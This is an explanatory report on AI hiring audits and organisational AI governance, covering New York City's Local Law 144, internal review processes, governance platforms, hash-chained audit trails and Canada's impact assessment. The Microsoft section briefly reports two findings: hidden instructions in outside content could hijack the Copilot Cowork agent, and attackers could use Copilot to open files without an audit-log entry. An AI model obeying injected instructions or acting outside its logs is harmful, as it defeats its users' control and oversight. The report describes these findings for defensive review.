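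Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote and enforces the detailed rules, changed the formula for these tools during drafting. An early version compared the groups' average scores, and the final one compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on these formulas, argues that neither can reliably detect bias because neither considers the whole range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and fifty men score 90, fifty women score 60, and everyone else scores 40. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though an employer that interviews the fifty highest scorers will interview only men.

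DCWP proposed two versions of the rules and held a hearing for public comment after each (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the final rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the employer's whole decision process. They also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors could follow the rules and examine quite different things.

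### How many employers published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the fullest study of what employers did. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Once their results were checked, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both.

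These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden the report somewhere the students did not look. Employers can also notify candidates by post or email, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from a plain violation. The paper calls this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but cannot calculate their share of all the employers the law covers.

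The sample also came mainly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The data come from the law's first months, and publication may have risen or fallen since. Few employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of the 26 that did said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That choice might protect New York applicants from a biased tool, or it might only let the employer avoid an audit.

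The published reports were very favourable. Excluding duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. Interviews in a companion study suggest a reason. People who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city took down a report with ratios under 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups, because these groups made up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules allow this.

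Job seekers gained little from what employers did publish. The students found the search frustrating, and privacy policies, pay audits and diversity statements often confused them. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help job seekers decide whether to apply. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. This is "informing" on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, though many candidates did not receive the information.

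### What the State Comptroller found

Enforcement has been equally weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

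Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and method, and public posting. The department had found its 32 companies in collections of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review therefore covered employers that had already shown some willingness to comply, and could not show how many others had published nothing.

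The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Helpline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A better helpline would not solve the whole problem, because job seekers who receive no notice may not know that a tool scored their application.

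*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely used. The review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller on at least one point, because the department can examine what employers have published without waiting for a complaint.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources explained its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better records of complaints, more technical help and closer reviews of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the cases the Comptroller had found.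 Like the audit offices Bovens describes, the Comptroller could expose the department's failings but could not make it correct them.

### Why the law is easy to avoid

The definition of a covered tool explains much of this. The statute applies when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rule, available in Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The rule covers an employer that interviews the fifty highest scorers, but not one that weights the score at 30% and experience and a written test at 35% each, even though the score may still decide who gets an interview. Since the employer describes its own process, it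 effectively determines whether the law applies, and *Null Compliance* found no formal way for applicants to challenge that decision.

An employer that admits it is covered by Local Law 144 may have reason to keep a poor result private. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 doesn't break the law, but anyone bringing a discrimination claim could use it as evidence. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single violation at the top daily rate, and some discrimination cases cost far more. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, whereas the federal government has told its agencies to give such claims low priority. The state law makes it riskier to publish a bad audit, and also riskier to use a tool without testing it. A careful employer might therefore test in private. DLA Piper advises employers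 to consider reviewing their audits with outside lawyers under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings confidential.

Local Law 144 also puts the duty to commission an audit on employers, but most of them rent their tools from software vendors, which hold the training data and can change the model. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere, so the employer often cannot give the auditor full access or fix a fault. There is no central register of audits. A public list of covered employers, with a link to each report, would have spared the students most of their searching, although it would not have included employers that declared themselves exempt.

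Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. It names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and law firms have an interest in warning clients of trouble. More investigators could find missing notices and defective audits, but they could not make an employer publish an audit for a tool that the rule excludes from the law.

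| Instrument | Duty | Who is involved | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice at work | Employer gives notice before using a high-risk system | Affected workers and their representatives, informed only | Binding; mostly from 2 December 2027; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers assess harms before first use and notify the authority | Affected groups, whom the deployer must list but need not consult | Binding from 2 December 2027; national penalties |
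| EU Code of Practice | Signatories have the riskiest general-purpose models tested externally, with exceptions | Independent evaluators | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Collect and use outside feedback | Users, independent assessors, affected communities where the organisation sees a need | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a documented AI management system | Interested parties; certification auditors | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
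| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on impact assessment | Interested parties | Voluntary |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Annual bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Independent auditor; candidates, informed only | In force since July 2023; $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Notify employees of AI use; avoid discriminatory effects | Employees | In force since January 2026; detailed rules still in draft in June |
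| Connecticut SB5 | Written notice about employment tools | Applicants and employees | Binding from October 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large developers | Auditors | Binding from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | State officials and the public, informed only | Binding from January 2027; fines up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Arrangements for outside checking of AI and for its auditors | Private verifiers and auditors | Signed September 2026 |
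| White House Accord | Monitor systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies and the reviewers they engage | Voluntary; no legal penalty |

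## How do several departments review an AI system together?

Employers covered by New York City's audit law or the EU's AI Act must notify people, assess harms or commission an audit, but they decide which staff do the work. One department can rarely do it all. A lawyer can read the contract for a hiring tool but usually cannot test the tool, and a data scientist who can test it may not know which differences between groups the law forbids. In an internal review, departments answer different questions, and the employer must then combine their answers into one decision.

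### Seven steps, and who can refuse at each

Published processes differ in detail, but together they give a sequence of seven steps. First, the person who wants the system, usually a manager, registers it and describes its purpose, supplier and users, and the people it affects. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for government AI, also requires teams to assess non-AI alternatives. The manager's superior can refuse the request at this point, and the governance office, which runs the review process, can refuse it if the description is incomplete. The whole process depends on this step because unregistered systems are not reviewed.

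The governance office then sorts proposals by risk, so that a program that summarises meetings goes through a different review from one that ranks job applicants. The office can do much of the sorting with a short questionnaire. It can refuse a proposal without further review if the organisation has banned that kind of use.

For a risky system, the office assigns reviewers from departments such as legal, privacy, security and data science. Depending on how strict the process is, each reviewer can either block the project on a point within their own field or only comment. The choice of reviewers also determines which questions the review covers.

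Next, the project team hands over its documents and test results, and the reviewers run further tests. A reviewer can hold up the project until missing evidence arrives. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) warns from his work as a risk consultant that organisations become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. Before relying on a result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the outcome, and what it did not test. These questions matter especially for a bought system, because the supplier may have tested it for a different use.

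An executive or a review board with authority over the project team then approves the system, approves it with conditions, sends it back to the team, or rejects it. Each condition needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, or it may go unmet without anyone noticing.

Approval covers only the version and purpose that the reviewers examined. A new model, new data or a new group of users should reopen the review, and the governance office should be able to suspend the system in the meantime. This depends on engineers recognising that a change matters, and the supplier of a rented tool may change it without telling anyone. The Australian agency requires departments to track model versions and to test periodically after release. It recommends, but does not require, repeating old tests after each change to see whether anything has got worse.

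When something goes wrong, the staff running the system need to be able to switch it off before anyone knows the cause. Lawyers then decide whom the organisation must notify, and the original reviewers revise their assessment. The Australian standard requires a process for handling incidents and preventing repeats. Its 148 criteria specify what departments must do from design to retirement, but departments decide for themselves who can refuse approval. Organisations increasingly record all these steps in specialised software.

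### The five stages of Raji and colleagues

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) makes a detailed proposal for the evidence-gathering part of this process, an audit that a company's own staff would conduct before launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The audit borrows from aerospace, finance and medical devices, where manufacturers must keep a file showing how they designed a product and what risks they found. The paper illustrates the audit with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a program to screen reports of child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

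*Scoping.* The auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's ethical principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, while the product team supplies the system's requirements. The photo booth seems to risk little more than annoying customers, but a mistake by the screening program could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

*Mapping.* The auditors record who is building the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. They find that the photo booth could exclude autistic people, or people from cultures where smiling is not expected in formal photographs.

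*Artifact collection.* The auditors use a checklist to find missing documents, such as a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, or a datasheet, which describes how the training data was collected. They can sometimes make the product team write documents it should have written earlier.

*Testing.* The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they consider most important. They then rate each risk by combining its likelihood with its severity.

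In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles chosen at the start and plan repairs with the engineers. The consultancy might approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and making the smile trigger optional, but it might stall or cancel the screening program.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage its reputation. They do not settle how a company should choose which systems to audit, or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The auditors also report to managers, who still make the decision. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's ethical AI team, and both had left the company by February 2021. Gebru left in a dispute over a research paper that Google wanted her to withdraw.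 She said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had broken its code of conduct. Internal auditors' main advantage is direct access to a system, but they depend on the company for that access and for their jobs.

Parts of the framework have since become more common, though companies may have taken them from elsewhere. Model cards and datasheets, for example, predate it. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of industry research found wider use of both, along with internal audits and compulsory checklists. Marks describes NIST's draft sequence, TEVV-Athlon, which also moves from purpose to measurement to interpretation, but begins with the organisation's objectives and does not prescribe a list of tests.

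### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's process for reviewing AI systems. A council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Below it, division leaders and designated "champions" apply the rules within product groups. Employees who want to release a generative AI product answer a few factual questions, and their answers determine which requirements apply. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through review between July 2025 and June 2026.

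Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gives extra scrutiny to "sensitive uses". A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's disclosure *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that teams must notify the office of these uses. It distinguishes them from "restricted uses", on which the office places specific limits. Microsoft's current rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit restricted uses but allow sensitive uses after review.

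The sensitive-uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved autonomous features, such as agents that carry out tasks for a user. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the risk that hidden instructions in outside content could hijack Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. The reviewers were concerned that Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough about the user. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight. The developers made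 Copilot Health ask follow-up questions and added information written by Harvard Health on more than 500 conditions and treatments. They first released it only to selected adults in the United States.

Microsoft chose these examples itself, and they do not show which safeguards the developers would have added without a review. Microsoft's account of the programme gives the number of submissions but not the number of refusals. Biometric Update's 2023 trade-press article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain applications. Smith gave one example in 2019, saying that Microsoft had refused on human rights grounds to supply facial recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras.

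Microsoft also reports how it handles problems after release. In 2025 it adopted standard response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident. Its security centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million logs and reported no evidence of harm to customers.

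### Where work between departments breaks down

Interviews with practitioners suggest a less orderly process. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 people, including data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers, from 17 companies. Every participant had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the sample probably overstates how much of this work companies do.

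The participants had trouble translating between disciplines. Technical staff judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried customers but could not always turn those worries into a test. One product manager turned regular staff meetings into joint evaluations, where the whole team examined the model's errors in each use. A data scientist and a group of user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness measures through situations in healthcare. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports the same difficulty across many studies. Engineers often lack training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff, and people with legal or ethical expertise struggle to turn policies into instructions engineers can follow. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for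 it.

Lack of authority was another obstacle. A data scientist in the 2023 interviews proposed a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. A teammate then suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy assessment that every product team had to complete before launch. This worked because nobody had to persuade the teams to fill in another form, but the data scientist doubted the arrangement would last. Another participant rated fairness work from 1 to 10 because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Several participants who relied on numbers admitted these were a crude measure of the harm.

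Deng and colleagues also found that most participants' organisations did not count this work in annual appraisals. One engineer wrote a fairness course in their spare time, and the company later made it standard training for new staff. Colleagues often expected a single workshop to be enough. When a designer scheduled another, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time.

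Reviews can also come too late to change much, since questions attached to a launch form may reach a team only after it has built the product. The 2026 review found some improvement, as several recent studies describe teams that consider bias while still defining the problem. It also found that companies in regulated fields, including human resources, often formally require fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

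Formal processes do not guarantee cooperation either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based on observations of 15 meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023 and interviews with five of its staff. The researchers set out to help improve the organisation's responsible AI ("RAI") tools, but found that resistance among the intended users was the more pressing problem. The study covers a single organisation, but its method is valuable because only three of the 161 papers in the 2026 review used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

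*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a more settled division of labour among four practitioners who work at or with one e-commerce platform. One manager is responsible for red-teaming procedures, a compliance lead tests products before release and tracks the findings, and a risk specialist rates the severity of failures. This fits the wider shift from volunteers to formal roles, though four people are too few to show how common the arrangement is. When the work is divided this way, the person who finds a fault may have to convince someone else that it is serious.

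### Boards that advise and boards that decide

A thorough review can still fail to stop a project. In federally funded medical research in the United States, a hospital's managers cannot approve a study that its ethics board has rejected. Raji and colleagues cite medical ethics boards as a precedent, but the board they propose would only review projects and record its views. Many company ethics boards have had similarly little power.

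Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, and it kept its internal reviews.

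Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more productive board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive publicly proposed putting such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. It later set up a new advisory council. In December 2025 it began testing facial recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

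Axon's board could delay a product or embarrass the company, but it had no formal power to prevent either reversal. The internal, cross-department boards that Deng and colleagues describe in their 2026 review can include executives with authority over a product team, but those executives are also responsible for the company's sales. A board that makes decisions therefore needs written power to refuse, and its members need to be able to use that power without risking their jobs.

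### An invented hiring tool

In this invented example, a logistics company wants to buy a program that scores CVs for warehouse supervisor jobs. Last year 800 men and 400 women applied, and recruiters spent 100 hours reading their CVs. The head of recruitment wants the program to reject everyone who scores below 70. She registers the proposal before signing a contract, and the governance office classifies it as high-risk because it affects who gets a job.

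| Department | Question | Evidence | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Do high scores identify good supervisors? | Scores of 60 current supervisors beside their appraisals | Yes |
| Legal | Could the company defend the results against a discrimination claim? | The contract and the vendor's bias audit, with an impact ratio of 0.93 for women | Yes |
| Privacy | What applicant data does the vendor keep? | The contract and a diagram of where the data goes | Yes, if the vendor deletes CVs after a year |
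| Security | Who can open applicants' files? | The vendor's security test report | Yes |
| Data science | Does the program treat men and women alike among this company's applicants? | Scores for last year's 1,200 applicants | No |

The data scientist finds that 200 men (25%) and 70 women (17.5%) score at least 70. The women's impact ratio is 0.70, well below four-fifths, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The vendor had calculated its figure of 0.93 from the combined applicants to all its customers. The head of recruitment replies that an independent auditor has already passed the program.

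In this company only the legal, privacy and security departments can block a purchase, so the data scientist needs one of them to act. She sends the lawyer a page of statistics, which he does not know how to use. He withdraws his approval after she explains that the program passes seven women for every ten it would pass at the men's rate.

Lowering the cut-off to 60 would let through 320 men and 140 women and raise the ratio to 0.875. It would also add 190 telephone interviews of 20 minutes each, which would take up 63 of the 100 hours the program was meant to save. The data scientist then discovers that the program deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women. Without this penalty, 192 men and 84 women would score at least 70, which also gives a ratio of 0.875 but adds only six interviews. The vendor can remove the penalty, but that would take six weeks, and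 hiring starts in two weeks.

The head of recruitment wants to use the lower cut-off this season, and the lawyer wants to wait. The governance office sends the disagreement to a review board chaired by the chief operating officer, who has authority over both departments. The board refuses the program for this season, because the lower cut-off would save only 37 hours and the program would still apply a penalty that nobody can justify. It approves the program for next season on the condition that the vendor removes the penalty, a recruiter rereads any rejected CV if the applicant asks, and the data scientist repeats her test every quarter. If the ratio falls below 0.8, the company must stop using the program.

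Recruiters read this season's CVs themselves. If the head of recruitment had signed the contract first, the company would also be paying for a program it could not use. The following year, the vendor updates the model without telling its customers, and the quarterly test gives a ratio of 0.77. The governance office suspends the program that day, without another meeting, because the board has already set the limit.

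## What does AI governance software record, and who can see it?

The hypothetical logistics company could suspend its hiring program on the day of the bad test because its governance office knew which version the board had approved, the conditions of that approval, and the ratio below which the company had to stop using it. A company with a few AI systems can keep this information in a spreadsheet, but one with hundreds usually buys or builds a governance platform, software that stores the documents, test results and decisions from its reviews. Firms such as IBM, OneTrust and Credo AI sell these platforms. Outsiders rarely see the platform itself, only what organisations choose or have to publish, such as impact assessments, technical documents and entries in public registers.

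### The parts of a governance platform

AI governance software centres on an inventory with one entry for each AI system. An entry usually gives the system's purpose, owner, supplier and underlying model, the data it uses, its risk class, and whether it is proposed, live or retired. When a supplier changes or withdraws a model, staff can find every system that relies on it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. An inventory could have shown Belo's staff which services to repair first.

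An inventory lists only the systems that someone has registered. Some platforms also scan a company's cloud accounts for unregistered AI services, but a scan will probably miss a scoring formula in a manager's spreadsheet.

Each entry links to a list of risks, and each risk links to one or more controls, the measures meant to reduce it. A control has an owner, a deadline and a place to attach evidence. For example, the hiring program may reject suitable women because they have gaps in their employment. The controls for this risk are removing the penalty for gaps and running the quarterly test, and the evidence is the data scientist's results. Platforms also link controls to the clauses of laws and standards, so one test report can be evidence for several clauses. This saves work, but somebody at the vendor or the company has to judge whether the report meets the requirements of each clause.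 A control may be marked "complete" only because a member of staff attached a file.

The approval workflow turns the review sequence into a set of stages, such as "draft", "under review", "approved with conditions" and "suspended", with rules about who can move a system from one to the next. Role-based permissions give these rights to jobs, not to named people, so a new lawyer gains the old lawyer's rights on the first day. The logistics company might set them like this:

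| Role | Can read | Can change | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment | The entry for her program and its conditions | The description of its purpose | Whether to submit a request |
| Lawyer | The contract and all test results | The legal assessment | Whether to block on legal grounds |
| Data scientist | Applicants' scores without names, earlier results | Test results, until she submits them | Nothing |
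| Governance office | Everything | The risk class and the list of reviewers | Whether to suspend |
| Review board | Everything about the case | Its own reasons | Approval, conditions or refusal |
| Vendor | The company's questions to it | Its own answers | Nothing |
| Outside auditor | The records the company opens, for a set period | Nothing | Nothing |
| Job applicant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

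The software enforces whatever division of power the company has chosen. The data scientist still cannot stop a purchase, however clear her figures are, and applicants still cannot see anything in it. Permissions can prevent the head of recruitment from approving her own request, but they protect less against the platform's administrator, who can usually change them.

Version history keeps each earlier state of a document, with its date and author, so a reviewer can see that a team changed "adviser to recruiters" to "first screening of applicants" after the legal review. A good platform ties each approval to one version of the model and reopens the review when the version number changes. Reopening reviews this way works poorly for rented tools whose suppliers do not announce updates, as in the invented company, which discovered the change only through its quarterly test.

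### How an audit trail reveals tampering

An audit trail is a dated record of who did, changed or approved what, which the organisation keeps so that someone can check it later. The simplest protection is to stop users from editing it, but administrators could still rewrite an entry, and a reader outside the company could not tell. Chained hashes address this problem.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice find a second text that gives the same string. In a chained trail, the software adds the previous entry's hash to each new entry before calculating the new entry's hash. The hashes shown here are invented and have four characters, while real ones commonly have 64.

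| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data scientist records a ratio of 0.88 | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Data scientist records a ratio of 0.77 | 7c1a | e41b |
| 3 | Governance office suspends the program | e41b | 90d3 |

Suppose a manager who wants the program back gets an administrator to change 0.77 to 0.81 in entry 2. When the auditor recalculates that entry's hash, the result is 5d20, but entry 3 still contains e41b. The auditor knows somebody altered the trail at that point.

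A careful administrator could put 5d20 into entry 3, recalculate that entry's hash, and do the same for every later entry. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor already holds 90d3 and the rewritten trail ends in a different hash, the auditor can detect the forgery. The auditor can also use the saved hash to detect that an administrator has deleted the last few entries.

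Chaining protects an entry only after somebody has written it. If the data scientist had typed 0.81 in the first place, the chain would have preserved the false figure. A chain also cannot reveal an action that never produced an entry, as in the Microsoft incident in which Copilot could open files without leaving a trace in the customer's log.

Most platforms can also export records as a file. A regulator might get the test reports, the approvals and the audit trail, while an outside auditor gets somewhat less and the public gets a one-page summary. The company selects the records and removes confidential material, so a reader cannot easily know what is missing. If the records are hash-chained and the export includes the hash of each withheld entry, the reader can at least count how many were left out.

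Vendors' documentation describes these functions but is not evidence that they help. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that most evaluations of such tools measure how easy they are to use and pay little attention to whether they change how organisations develop AI. There is no independent evidence that a governance platform makes systems safer or leads review boards to reject more of them. A platform can make decisions quicker to find and harder for the people who made them to deny, which is useful if someone with authority checks the records.

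### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments have to publish some of the information a company would keep inside its governance platform. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Before using such a system, a department must complete an online questionnaire and release the results. The current version, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, replaced the previous one at the end of 2025. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department takes to reduce it.

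Each answer to a risk question adds a weighted number of points, up to 169 in total. The questions, which Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out, ask among other things whether the department considered a process without automation, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether staff can reverse the effects of a decision, and whether the training data represents the people the system will serve. Suppose a federal department adopts the program that flags welfare applications in the invented city. Its answers might produce these scores:

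| Area | Questions | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm, including how well staff can explain it | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision, meaning the type of service | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data, including personal information and bias | 16 | 55 | 27 |
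| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 95 |

A score of 95 is 56% of the maximum of 169, which puts the program in the third of four levels. The department then answers the mitigation questions, which are worth up to 75 points. If it earns at least 60 points (80%), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The program's score then falls to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and the program moves to Level II. There is no deduction below 60 points, so raising the mitigation score from 10 to 59 would leave the program at 95 and Level III. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, because each level spans about 25 percentage points and the deduction never exceeds 15 percentage points.

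The level determines how much the directive requires:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review before use | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must decide | The department's most senior official |
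| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice before development begins, testing, monitoring, and a way for people to challenge a decision. The invented program only flags applications, so a caseworker would decide at either level. But with the sixtieth mitigation point, the department would no longer need its most senior official's approval. The rule against automating the final decision later would also no longer apply, unless automating it pushed the score back up.

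Consultation is worth 10 mitigation points and the other measures are worth 65, so a department could score nothing for consultation and still reach 60. Under the tool's instructions, a team that does not know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score, which can lower the system's level. The department should correct such answers when it repeats the assessment just before launch, as the instructions require. The department answers the questions itself in both rounds and has to produce supporting evidence only if someone requests it.

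The department publishes the final results on a government website in English and French. It must review them on a schedule, and again when the system's functions or scope change. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that officials have revised the criteria and the scoring formula several times since the directive took effect in 2019. Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare. A claimants' association can still dispute specific published answers, such as a team's statement that the effects of a delayed payment are "most likely to be brief".

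### Documents for several kinds of reader

Companies publish other records, including model cards on a model's uses and performance, datasheets on its training data, and system cards or transparency notes on a whole product. The intended readers include engineers who may build on the model, auditors, regulators, journalists and users.

In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova tested such documents on readers outside the industry. Between July and October 2023, they interviewed 19 people, six legal or regulatory experts and 13 from civil society organisations. In hour-long sessions, the participants first described what information about a model they would want in an ideal document, then thought aloud while reading completed examples from Google, Microsoft or Meta. Finally, they discussed solutions to problems that the researchers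 put to them.

The participants thought the documents worth having but described four barriers to their usefulness:

- Companies treat the protection of end users as a secondary aim.
- Companies can choose to document models that reflect well on them and not those that carry the highest risk.
- Publication does not by itself make a company change anything.
- A document that lists improper uses can shift responsibility to users, who may never read it.

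Participants wanted the documents to protect people from harm, but believed companies used them to promote self-regulation and to influence what society expects of AI. They feared this would give companies more power over regulators and civil society. These are the perceptions of 19 people, 16 of them in the United States, and the researchers did not measure whether any document had those effects. One author worked at Microsoft and another did the research while there, which makes the critical findings somewhat more credible.

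Even a reader who trusts a model card may be unable to interpret its test scores. A card might report only that a model scored 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with several variants and subtopics. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a five-level path to each score. In the paper's example, the path shows that the score belongs to the MATH family of tests, appears in a collection by the firm Artificial Analysis, comes from a benchmark named MATH-500, covers only that benchmark's advanced questions, and measures accuracy.

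The researchers also built a working website that gathers scores from existing sources and shows which details are missing, who reported each score, and whether different reporters agree. It has separate views of the same record for researchers and policy staff. When they applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, developers had supplied none of these settings, while outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

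When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings might explain many of these differences, but readers cannot check this when the settings are not reported. The figures describe public reports, so developers may hold more detail privately. Because the proposal does not create new evidence, it would help a regulator see that only the developer had tested a model, but not whether the developer's score was right.

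### Public algorithm registers in the UK and the Netherlands

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a public body uses, with a description of each. The United Kingdom's register uses a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments and some related public bodies must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts directly with the public. For other public bodies, publishing is recommended but not required.

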